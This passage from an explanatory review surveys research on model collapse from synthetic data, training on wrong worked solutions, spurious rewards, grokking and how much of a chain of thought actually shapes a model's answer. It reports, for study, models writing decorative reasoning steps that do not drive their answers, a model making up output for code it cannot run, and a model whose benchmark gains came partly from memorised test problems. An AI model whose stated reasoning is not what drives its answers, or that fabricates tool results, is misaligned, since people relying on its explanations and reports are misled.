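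*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), the preprint of that paper, starts from a case that amounts to tossing biased coins. Suppose a model has one parameter, the probability of heads. In each generation it produces 50 tosses, and the share of heads becomes the new probability. The share varies randomly until a generation produces 50 heads or 50 tails, after which the model can never produce anything else. Now suppose every generation also includes one toss of a real coin. Even if the model has reached 100 per cent heads, the first real tail lowers the share to 50/51, and tails become possible again.

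So the remedy requires one new data point in every generation, which isn't clear from the announcement. That data point keeps the model from getting stuck but doesn't make it accurate. Another of their examples is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as emails per hour. If the true average is 8, their formula implies that the estimate of a model with one real observation per generation will fluctuate around 8 and typically be off by about 2, however much synthetic data the model gets. With 100 real observations per generation, the estimate would typically be off by 0.2.

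The other proposed remedy is to build prior assumptions into the fitting, for example by penalising extreme parameter values. This worked for the coins, but the Poisson model with the chosen prior still collapsed to zero without outside data. The researchers acknowledge that large neural networks have far more parameters relative to their data than the models in this theory. According to King's College London, there is similar evidence for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and tests on larger networks are still to come.

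### Skipping what the model already knows

Another news story, *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026), covered a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* of a training method that slows collapse. Parker wrote that with this method, models could tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they showed signs of collapse. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues describe the method, called truncated cross-entropy, in a preprint. They tested it on two language models with about a billion parameters each (Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3), on an image model and on mixtures of bell curves.

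The method relies on models giving unusually high probabilities to text they wrote. During training, it ignores every token whose probability under the model is already above a threshold, such as 0.9. A token with a probability of 0.95 then contributes nothing to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.5 contributes its usual 0.69. This shifts training toward the less predictable tokens, where the rare material is.

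The experiment had six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data and the researchers added one new portion of real text, so the share of real text fell from 100 per cent to about a sixth. The figure of 2.3 compares only how many rewrites the first portion could go through before Llama's score on a test of facts from that portion fell below 75 per cent. Ordinary training reached that point between the first and second rewrite, and the new method after about three. The preprint's conclusion gives a factor of 1.7 instead.

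### Does collapse affect reasoning?

Most of these studies measured how well models predict text or how varied their output is, and neither measures reasoning. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites research in which language models stayed fluent while losing facts, and other research in which code models got worse when trained repeatedly on their own output. The second finding is relevant because writing code takes some reasoning, but we can't tell from it whether the models lost a problem-solving method or just some details of a programming language.

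Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues do report a reasoning test, GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems that take several steps. The training data for this part of the study mixed Wikipedia text with examples from GSM8K and from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Llama's scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | Real data only | After five synthetic rounds | Same, with truncated cross-entropy |
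|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 8.1 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 63.1 | 52.0 | 54.2 |
| BLiMP (grammar) | 76.3 | 72.1 | 77.6 |
| Facts from the training text | 63.6 | 68.7 | 71.0 |

The score for facts rose, probably because each stage added new text. The mathematics score fell by about a quarter, and Gemma's fell from 6.2 to 3.9. But these models could solve few of the problems to begin with. A drop of 2.2 points is about 30 problems out of some 1,300, and chance could explain much of it. The drop on HellaSwag is much clearer, but a model can do well on that test by predicting what usually happens next, which is closer to pattern matching than to reasoning.

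These scores are also hard to attribute to collapse. A model that solves 8 per cent of mathematics problems presumably writes mostly wrong solutions when it rewrites the mathematics data. Wrong examples and lost variety then both harm the next model, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Why checking changes the result

In all the chains so far, a model's output goes back into training without anyone checking whether it is correct. For mathematics and code, developers can often check it by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the program. This check adds information that the model didn't have, much as real data does.

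Checking a model's answers before training another model on them raises the share of correct examples, just as a web filter does when it keeps correct documents at a higher rate than wrong ones. If a model answers 60 per cent of a set of problems correctly, a checker that accepts every correct answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones raises the correct share of the next model's training examples to about 97 per cent. The next model may then do better than 60 per cent, and the same check removes most of its new mistakes before a third model trains on them. Sheikh's Qwen model, described in the previous section, learned from its own correct solutions in this way.

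A model can also check its own output, but how well this works depends largely on how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, prove that errors in repeated training grow exponentially without enough real data, and that a model can limit them by filtering its output according to its own confidence. This filter needs no outside information, but it can't catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence. If the model assigns high confidence to 7 × 8 = 54, for example, the filter will keep that answer. Filtering for confidence may also favour the predictable text that truncated cross-entropy is meant to ignore, so it could reduce variety even if it protects accuracy.

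Outside checks can also make the data less varied. Suppose half the problems are easy and the model solves them 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are hard and it solves them 10 per cent of the time. If it tries each problem once and keeps the correct solutions, the hard problems shrink from half of the data to a tenth. After a few rounds they could almost disappear. The developers still have the list of problems, though, so they can let the model try the hard ones more often until it has enough correct solutions to each. If the model never solves a problem, the solution has to come from a person or a stronger model.

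Distillation from a stronger model usually involves only one step from teacher to student, so errors have little chance to build up over generations. The student can still be worse than the teacher in other ways, like the student models that loop more often. Checking the final answer also doesn't guarantee that the steps leading to it are sound.

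## What does a model learn from wrong worked answers?

A model can get better at solving problems by training on worked solutions that end in wrong answers, as long as many of the steps are sound and the wording is close to its own. Training on solutions that are wrong throughout makes it worse. Some models have also improved after training with irrelevant steps or random rewards. Irrelevant steps may help by letting a model do more computation before it answers, while random rewards seem mostly to bring out abilities it already had.

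### Useful steps in solutions with wrong answers

Developers who fine-tune models on worked solutions usually throw out those with wrong final answers. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, kept them. They had a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters write 64 solutions to each training problem, and sorted these by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models on one kind of solution at a time, with correct solutions written by people as a third option. The best scores of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, in per cent, were:

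| Test | Human-written, correct | Model-written, wrong answers | Model-written, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown (number puzzles) | – | 16 | 36 |

In Countdown, the player combines three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, and the dataset has no human solutions.

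The GSM8K result is the most striking. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, scoring 39 per cent after training on human solutions and 59 per cent after training on wrong answers. The 2-point gain on MATH amounts to ten questions out of 500, so it means little by itself. All these figures are the highest scores reached at any point in training, which inflates every column.

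Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which is style. Before training, the small Gemma had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions to MATH problems and about 0.58 on the model-written ones, so the model-written solutions were closer to what it would have written itself. When the large Gemma reworded the human solutions, training on them raised the small model's score from 17 to 20 per cent. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma went from 30 to 37 per cent, its best result with any training set. But the rewording barely changed how predictable the text was, so it may have helped in some other way, for example by making skipped steps clearer.

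The second explanation is that a wrong answer often follows mostly correct work. The researchers read 10 solutions with wrong answers from each of two models, and found only minor problems in 6 of one model's and 7 of the other's. They also read 10 solutions with right answers from each model, and found fundamental flaws in 4 of one model's and 2 of the other's. In one flawed solution, the model had to count the ways to choose a programme of courses. It described overlapping cases, counted three ways for each, and reached the correct total of nine by luck.

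To test how flawed solutions affect training, the researchers had the large Gemma write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They then trained the small Gemma on different mixtures of these and solutions that reached the right answer. Its score on MATH was 23 per cent with no flawed solutions, 18 with a quarter, 14 with half, 12 with three quarters and 8 when all of them were flawed. The last score is below the 12 per cent it got before fine-tuning. The flawed solutions were about as close to the small Gemma's own style as the good ones, with a starting loss of 0.59. So although a familiar style makes a solution easier to learn from, it doesn't make up for bad content.

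### Poor solutions that hurt

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, seem to report the opposite, that low-quality solutions broadly damage a model. They fine-tuned models that had only been through pretraining, mainly from the Qwen3 family, on about 20,000 solutions. A larger Qwen3 model wrote most of these, and a program kept only the solutions to mathematics problems that had correct final answers. The 14-billion-parameter model's scores, in per cent, were:

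| Fine-tuning solutions | AIME (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Short, human-written | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 |
| Short, model-written | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Long, model-written | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Long, model-written, Countdown only | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

The "low-quality" solutions are the short human-written ones, which leave out steps but don't generally end in wrong answers. So the two papers' findings are more consistent than their summaries suggest. In both, human-written solutions gave the worst results where the researchers tested them, and text from a related, stronger model gave better results.

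Ren and colleagues attribute the damage to the quality of the solutions, but their comparison also changes the style. The better solutions came from a model in the same family as the one they trained, and the two presumably write in similar styles. A fairer test would have that model reword the human solutions without adding the missing steps. If the damage mostly disappeared, the cause would be style, and if it remained, the missing steps.

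The long solutions contain a chain of thought in which the model tries an approach, backs out of it and checks its results. Models learned to write solutions of this length before they learned to use these methods well. Early in training, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote very long answers in which it kept trying unproductive approaches, and its scores on several tests fell. Later its answers became shorter and its scores rose above their starting level. Researchers who stop training after one pass through the data can therefore mistake a temporary drop in scores for a failure to learn.

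The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, never got past this stage. Trained on the same solutions, it gained little or got worse on every test, and its answers stayed long. Ren and colleagues conclude that weak models copy the wordiness of reasoning without the procedure. The looping student models described earlier also learned only the easy part of good examples.

### Must the steps be correct?

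It is hard to judge whether a chain of thought written in ordinary prose is valid. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in a group led by Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University, avoided this problem in *Beyond Semantics* by using mazes. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a 30 by 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of every step taken by the standard search algorithm A*, and a correct path. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. A program could check each step a model wrote against the rules of A*.

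The researchers then swapped the traces between examples, so that each maze came with the search record of a different maze but still with its own correct path. On new mazes of the same type, the models found a valid path this often:

- 10.0 per cent of the time after training with no traces
- 79.9 per cent after training with correct traces
- 83.3 per cent after training with swapped traces

With another type of maze, models trained on swapped traces scored 89.1 per cent, against 56.2 per cent for models trained on correct ones. On cave-like mazes, which neither kind of training had included, the scores were 95.4 and 62.1 per cent. When the models trained on swapped traces wrote a valid path, the trace before it was never valid.

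The flawed solutions that hurt Gemma also ended in wrong answers, whereas every example here ends in a correct path, which may explain the apparent conflict between the results. A model can learn to ignore a trace if the trace is never relevant. It still gets practice with how moves in a maze work, and more text in which to compute before it answers. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy dropped, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100 per cent. This makes sense if a model can learn either to use traces or to ignore them, but struggles when it can't distinguish relevant traces from irrelevant ones. The group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), likewise suggests that a consistent pattern in the traces matters more than their meaning.

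Models trained on correct traces mostly wrote valid ones at first. On mazes like those in training, 97.7 per cent of correct paths followed a valid trace. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, this fell to 51.8 per cent, and the model found far fewer paths. Rewarding models only for correct paths could also make those paths less likely to follow a valid trace. For one model, such training raised the share of correct paths from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of those paths with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

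Correct steps aren't necessary for this task, at least in small models, though models may still use correct steps when they have them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati thinks reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, but every researcher interviewed accepted that findings about small open models may not apply to the newest ones.

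### Dots instead of words

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) replaced the chain of thought with meaningless dots. The main task was to decide whether any three numbers in a list sum to zero when each digit position is added separately and only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A model with 34 million parameters couldn't solve long lists when it had to answer immediately, but it reached 100 per cent accuracy when a row of dots came between the list and the answer.

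The dots help because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation at each position in the text, so more positions let it do more work in parallel. The model can add the first and second items at one dot and the first and third at another, then look for an item that completes any of these pairs.

But dots can't replace a written chain of thought when each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, because only the written chain lets the model read its intermediate results back in. The model also learned to use dots only when its training set included written solutions that split the task into independent pairs. It didn't learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did no better on common tests when they used dots.

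Filler text now modestly improves the accuracy of some larger models. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on a task called two-fact addition from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent. Counting tokens raised the accuracy of Kimi K2, another open model, from 27.3 to 35.6 per cent. The filler helped only when it came after the question, as we would expect if the model uses it to work on the problem.

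### How many steps affect the answer?

Dots show that a model can compute without meaningful steps, but not how often it ignores the steps it writes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured this on mathematics problems. They slightly altered the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much the probability of its original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score of a step is

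score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose a step checks an earlier result. If the earlier steps are intact, altering the check lowers the probability of the answer only from 0.98 to 0.97, because the model can still use the earlier result. If the earlier steps are altered, the check is the only sound source left, and altering it lowers the probability from 0.40 to 0.10. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155, whereas the first drop alone would make the check look almost useless.

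Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35 per cent of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30 per cent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the Nemotron model's steps and had it answer from the rest, its accuracy stayed almost the same. When they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead, its accuracy fell quickly and severely.

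They also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of its own shortened solutions. Its solutions to new MATH problems then averaged 488 tokens instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88 per cent. (The paper describes this as a 66 per cent reduction, but by these figures it is a third.)

The share of decorative steps probably overstates how many steps are useless. The test makes the model answer immediately, so it can miss steps that matter because they shape later ones. For example, deciding to rewrite an expression in sines and cosines may determine the rest of a solution without changing the model's guess at that moment. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture every way a step can affect the answer.

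Still, some written steps don't affect the model's answer. In one example, after the researchers altered earlier numbers, a model gave the wrong answer despite having a correct check available. They found a direction in the model's internal state associated with high-scoring steps. Pushing the state in that direction during the check corrected up to about 51 per cent of such errors, so the model was evidently able to use checks that it didn't use by default.

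### Habits triggered by the form of a prompt

Fine-tuning can teach bad habits even if every example is fine on its own. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble fine-tuning data from many separate sets, each with its own purpose and quirks. A model may then learn to connect a quirk of the prompts with the style of the replies. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

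Anthropic's training data isn't public, so the researchers looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model whose data is. They found several accidental links:

- The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, 85 per cent of them in a single set of programming exercises. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with computer code that nobody asked for.
- In one mathematics set, 23 per cent of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 per cent in the other mathematics sets. In the same set, 65 per cent of the replies use a Python algebra package. Tülu 3 can't run Python, but it sometimes makes up the package's output. Adding LaTeX to ordinary problems increased its use of the package by half and lowered its accuracy.
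- Many data-extraction exercises have headings like "Context:" and expect a one-word reply. When the researchers put 1,500 logic questions into that layout, Tülu 3 used 70 per cent fewer tokens, often skipping the working, and its accuracy fell by 14 per cent. Another model, Qwen2-7B, hardly changed.

The last two cases are close to template-following, except that the prompt's layout, rather than the problem's content, triggers the template. They also resemble the thought-skipping of the models trained on tweets. Here the cause is a habit, since the same questions got better answers in their normal layout.

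The best evidence that the data causes such habits comes from retraining. Tülu 3's data has about 250 examples that correct a false premise in a question, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The corrections are accurate, but none of these examples has a true premise that the model should accept. The model learned to deny true premises as well, and replied that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained new versions with fewer of these examples, or with added questions about real inventors, and both changes made false denials rarer.

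### Rewards at random

Feedback can be wrong, just as examples can. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model typically writes several answers to a problem, and a program rewards the correct ones. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less so. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned the rewards at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, still gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. In the paper's first version, Shao and colleagues also reported a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers.

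*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the effect of random rewards to a safety limit in the training method, which discourages a token's probability from moving more than, say, 20 per cent in one update. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a permitted range of 0.4 to 0.6, and random rewards push it up and down about equally. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the range is 0.68 to 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, the upper limit never restricts this token's rise, but the lower limit still restricts its fall. On balance, random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

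Qwen2.5-Math tends to write code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of its solutions containing code from 65 to over 90 per cent. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models had no similarly useful habit, and random rewards often didn't improve their performance.

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had memorized the test. When they showed it the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. It also gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of these incomplete problems. Its completion rate was zero on problems published after its release. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's developers acknowledge possible contamination from MATH.

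The size of the gain was also misleading. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's starting score was much lower when it was prompted in a chat format it hadn't been trained on. Much of the apparent improvement from training came from adapting to this format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly criticise several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for reporting starting scores that don't match official or standardised results.

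To avoid leaked test problems, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's answers, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best. They conclude that leaked problems explain the gains on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that bad rewards switch a model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

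Leaked problems probably explain much of the Qwen result, but they can't explain all of it. Long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways besides being new, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, although the model almost never wrote code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, calls the question open but notes that Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME problems.

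### Abilities that were already there

The newest experiments suggest that the gains depend on what a model has already learned. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its development on newly generated mathematics problems. Even correct rewards barely helped the versions from early in pretraining. With versions from later in pretraining, correct rewards worked but random ones had only a weak effect. After the model began midtraining, which uses more task-focused data, random rewards could produce large gains too.

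In one experiment, researchers trained two versions of a model, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly into midtraining, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so the difference must come from the models. Individual runs varied widely. The best one, in a variant of the experiment that used different answers, went from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent. But picking the best of 16 runs by test score requires knowing the right answers, so the averages are a better guide to what random rewards achieve.

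Mao and colleagues then replaced the training questions with random tokens. With an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best run's score on real problems still rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23 per cent. Meaningless questions can't teach arithmetic, so the training presumably strengthened the model's habit of answering such instructions with a worked solution in the right form.

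Existing ability also helps explain why Countdown solutions raised Qwen3's AIME score from 14.7 to 41.7 per cent in the work by Ren and colleagues. A number game doesn't teach the algebra and geometry that AIME requires, so the model must have known much of it already. It could learn from Countdown to try something, check it and go back. The same solutions hardly improved the AIME score of InternLM2.5, a larger model with weaker reasoning. Likewise, Sheikh's damaged model recovered its mathematical ability after five updates.

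### Testing for new reasoning

A higher score can mean that a model learned a new method, or only that it now uses the right format more often. Each experiment needs a different test to separate the two:

| Training or measurement | Result that would point to reasoning |
|---|---|
| Solutions with wrong answers | The model also improves on unfamiliar kinds of problem, and by more than after training on equally familiar wording with unrelated steps |
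| Long Countdown solutions | They help much more than equally long ones swapped between puzzles |
| Maze traces | Altering a step in the trace changes the path accordingly, and the method works on larger mazes |
| Dots | Accuracy rises on new tasks that need more computation, without special training for those tasks |
| Decorative steps | Altering a step and letting the model continue changes its later steps and its answer in the way the altered step implies |
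| Links between prompt and reply | The model solves a problem equally well in any layout |
| Random rewards | Average scores rise on new problems, compared with a model that already uses the right format |

It is also useful to compare a trained model with several attempts by the same model before this training. If the earlier model already solves a problem once in 16 tries, training may only make it more consistent. Wu and colleagues made this comparison on their random arithmetic problems, using a program that scored each answer by how close it was to the true value. After training with correct rewards, Qwen scored higher than the best of its 16 attempts before training. This is fairly good evidence that it had learned to combine simple calculations into longer ones, although more attempts might have narrowed the gap. Qwen trained with random rewards didn't beat the best of 16, and neither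 did Llama, even with correct rewards.

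## What in the training data leads a model to learn steps?

Models learn to work in steps when their training examples cover enough cases of each step and the text contains the information the next step depends on. These conditions are separate from how clean the data is, so a training set can be correct, varied and free of duplicates and still produce a model that only memorises.

### Memorising first, learning the rule later

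The clearest evidence on coverage comes from tiny models and tasks with a limited number of cases. One such task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. A clock with 97 numbers has 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs of numbers to add.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters on randomly chosen entries from tables like this one and tested them on the remaining entries. The numbers were arbitrary symbols to the model, so it could learn how the numbers relate only from the examples.

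In their best-known run, the researchers trained a model on half of the division table for the same 97 numbers. It got almost all the training cases right within 1,000 training steps, but stayed near chance on new cases until about step 100,000 and needed nearly a million steps to get almost all of them right. The researchers called this late generalisation grokking. They had switched off weight decay in this run to make the delay easier to see. For most of the run, the model behaved like the learner that stores every sum in a table, and only at the end like the one that knows a rule.

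Models took longer when they saw less of the table. On a task about rearranging five objects, when the models saw between 25 and 30 per cent of the cases, each percentage point less lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50 per cent. With much more data, the delay largely disappeared.

Coverage helps only if the cases share a rule that the network can find. Power and colleagues' models never learned the formula x³ + xy² + y, even when trained on 95 per cent of its table. *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of table that look like noise. One was modular addition with its rows, columns and answers renamed at random. The other obeyed only a Sudoku-like rule that each symbol occurs once in every row and column. All 30 runs on the renamed addition tables memorised the training cases and then generalised, with a median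 accuracy of 100 per cent on new cases. The 24 runs on the other tables also memorised their training cases, but got less than 0.14 per cent of the new ones right.

### How much of the table is enough?

Studies of modular addition have found different thresholds for the share of cases a model must see before it generalises. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), models generalised after seeing 35 per cent of the cases, but not 25 per cent or less. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), 40 per cent wasn't quite enough, but 45 per cent was. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20 per cent. The models and training settings differ, and a run that hadn't generalised when researchers stopped it might have done so with more training.

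The percentage of sums in the training data can understate how much the model has seen. Because a + b equals b + a, a model that has seen one order has in a sense seen the other, so a random 40 per cent of the ordered sums covers about 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent of the unordered ones.

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) offer a partial explanation of the delay. They prove that early in training, while a network still behaves like a much simpler kind of model, it can't do well on new sums unless it has seen a fixed share of all possible sums. Later the network leaves this phase and, if its parameters stay small, can generalise from substantially fewer examples.

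A single training run is poor evidence of what leads a model to learn steps. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) repeated 300 runs of a 12,000-parameter model, changing only the number of processor threads, which slightly alters rounding. In 49 cases, this changed whether the model generalised, although the overall success rate stayed about the same.

In Ootani's main task, a model computes the last digit of a × b + c × d, which has 10,000 possible cases. With about 8 per cent of the cases in the training set, none of ten runs succeeded. Four succeeded with 20 per cent, and all ten with 30 per cent. Ootani then split the task between two models, each trained on one part. With the same total number of examples, the pair succeeded in all ten runs and the single model in none. A single model that learned to write out the intermediate results also failed every time.

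The likely reason is that the parts are so small. Multiplying two digits and adding two digits each have only 100 cases, so a few hundred examples can cover nearly all of them. Ootani concludes that the two models memorised their parts. Together they still solved problems that neither had seen, because Ootani had fixed the order in which they worked.

Language models trained on ordinary text show a similar but less sharp transition. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, found that the transition was smoother on language data and that the data threshold rose with model size. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that large models see most of their training text only once, so they don't spend long repeating examples they have already memorised. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), large models also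 start to generalise at different times in different subjects.

*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) argues that a model learns to combine facts internally only if its training text contains enough derived facts for each basic one. For example, "Anna is Clara's grandmother" is a derived fact because it follows from the basic facts "Anna is Ben's mother" and "Ben is Clara's father". Ordinary text often has too few derived facts, but developers can generate more.

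### What a model can infer from examples alone

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage exactly. Suppose each problem is a three-letter code whose answer is a number, and that in the training set, AB and CD have always given the same answer when followed by the same third letter. If the training set contains ABE with the answer 7, a learner can infer that the answer to CDE is also 7. A new problem is covered if a chain of such substitutions turns it into one from the training set.

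The researchers trained GPT-2 models on problems like this, with 50 symbols and random rules. On problems outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 2 per cent, however long training lasted. On problems within the coverage, accuracy depended on how often the model had seen two fragments behave alike, and one shared context was rarely enough. Because the rules were random, the model had no other evidence to use, so this boundary might not apply to tasks with more regularity, such as arithmetic. Training on intermediate steps reduced the number of examples needed.

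Steps can also connect facts that never occur together in the training text. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but neither is likely to contain the phrase "the climate of France's capital". A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use what it learned from both pages.

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) tested this with artificial worlds of 100 variables. Each variable was either 0 or 1, and some influenced others. Each training sample showed only a small group of variables, and certain pairs never appeared together. The model then had to estimate one variable in such a pair from the other, either directly or after writing down values for variables outside the pair.

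Writing the intermediate values helped a great deal when the training samples had shown neighbouring variables, meaning ones that influence each other. It helped little when each sample had shown almost all the variables at once. If the variables had been grouped in ways unrelated to their real influences, the model had no reliable steps to combine. Writing irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help either.

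Small samples also made learning faster. A model trained on complete samples, with no pairs held back, needed more than three times as much training before its direct answers were as accurate as the answers the small-sample model reached with steps. But when two variables did appear together in training, the small-sample model predicted one from the other almost perfectly without steps. These worlds are far simpler than real text, and the researchers chose ones with strong influences between variables.

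### Solutions as paths on a graph

Adding long numbers by hand shows why learning steps can take so few examples. Each column requires only two digits and a possible carry from the previous column, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. The 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers contain 181 of these cases, and the 19 missing ones all combine a carry with a zero. A learner that stored each of the 181 cases separately could solve 347 + 238 but not 357 + 208, which requires the missing case of 5 + 0 with a carry.

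Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, turn this idea into a general theory. They assume that the next token of a solution depends only on the last c tokens. Each possible sequence of c tokens is a point on a graph, known as a de Bruijn graph, and writing a token moves the solution along an edge to another point. If c is 2 and the text ends in AB, writing C leads from AB to BC. A complete solution is a path from a starting point to an answer, and the graph has no cycles, so every path ends. A model that has learned the edges separately can combine them into paths it has never seen.

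The first theorem limits how many examples this takes. Let |E| be the number of edges. If the training examples are complete solutions picked at random, with every solution equally likely, then

average number of examples needed ≤ |E| / ε

Here "needed" means that, for all but a share ε of the possible solutions, every edge has occurred in at least one example.

Suppose a solution passes through 11 stages with 10 possible points at each, and any point can lead to any point of the next stage. This graph has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 edges but 10¹¹, or 100 billion, solutions. For ε = 0.05, the theorem guarantees that 1,000 / 0.05 = 20,000 examples are enough to cover 95 per cent of the solutions on average. Roughly 500 would be enough in this graph, because each example contains ten edges and no edge is rare.

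The proof treats each edge separately. Suppose an edge lies on a share p of all solutions. After t examples, it is still missing with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, and a missing edge puts at most a share p of the solutions out of reach, so the expected loss is at most p(1 − p)ᵗ. Summed over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, this bound equals 1 whatever p is, because rarer edges take longer to appear but fewer solutions need them. The total for all edges is therefore at most |E|, and a standard inequality converts this total into the limit of |E|/ε.

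### Why short examples can be enough

After c steps, a solution has replaced everything its next step depends on. A solution can therefore get from a starting point to any given edge in at most about c steps, and from there to an answer in about c more. Nadgir and colleagues prove that for a certain family of graphs, solutions of at most 2c + 1 steps contain every edge.

For a vocabulary of 40 tokens and c = 2, with no more than two starting points and two answers, their formulas give a graph with these properties:

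- at most 32,800 edges
- at least 4 × 10²⁰ solutions
- a longest solution of at least 74 steps
- every edge contained in some solution of 5 steps or fewer

Small transformers trained on random paths through such graphs behaved much as the theory predicts. The number of examples they needed grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of edges, with about 7,600 needed for a graph with 1,000 edges. Some models learned more than 95 per cent of the paths after seeing as few as one in 100 billion of them. However, the standard was lenient, since a path counted as learned if the model gave it more than a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely.

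The structure also had to be visible in the text. The researchers disguised the same paths by swapping the symbols in each block of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, using a different fixed key for each block. A learner that worked out the keys would have needed no more examples than before. The transformers needed many more, consistent with the larger number of edges in the disguised text.

The theorems concern which steps occur in the training data, but a model may fail to learn a step that occurs there. They also apply only where the last c tokens are enough to determine the next step, which in many real solutions depends on something much further back.

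### Writing down the current equation

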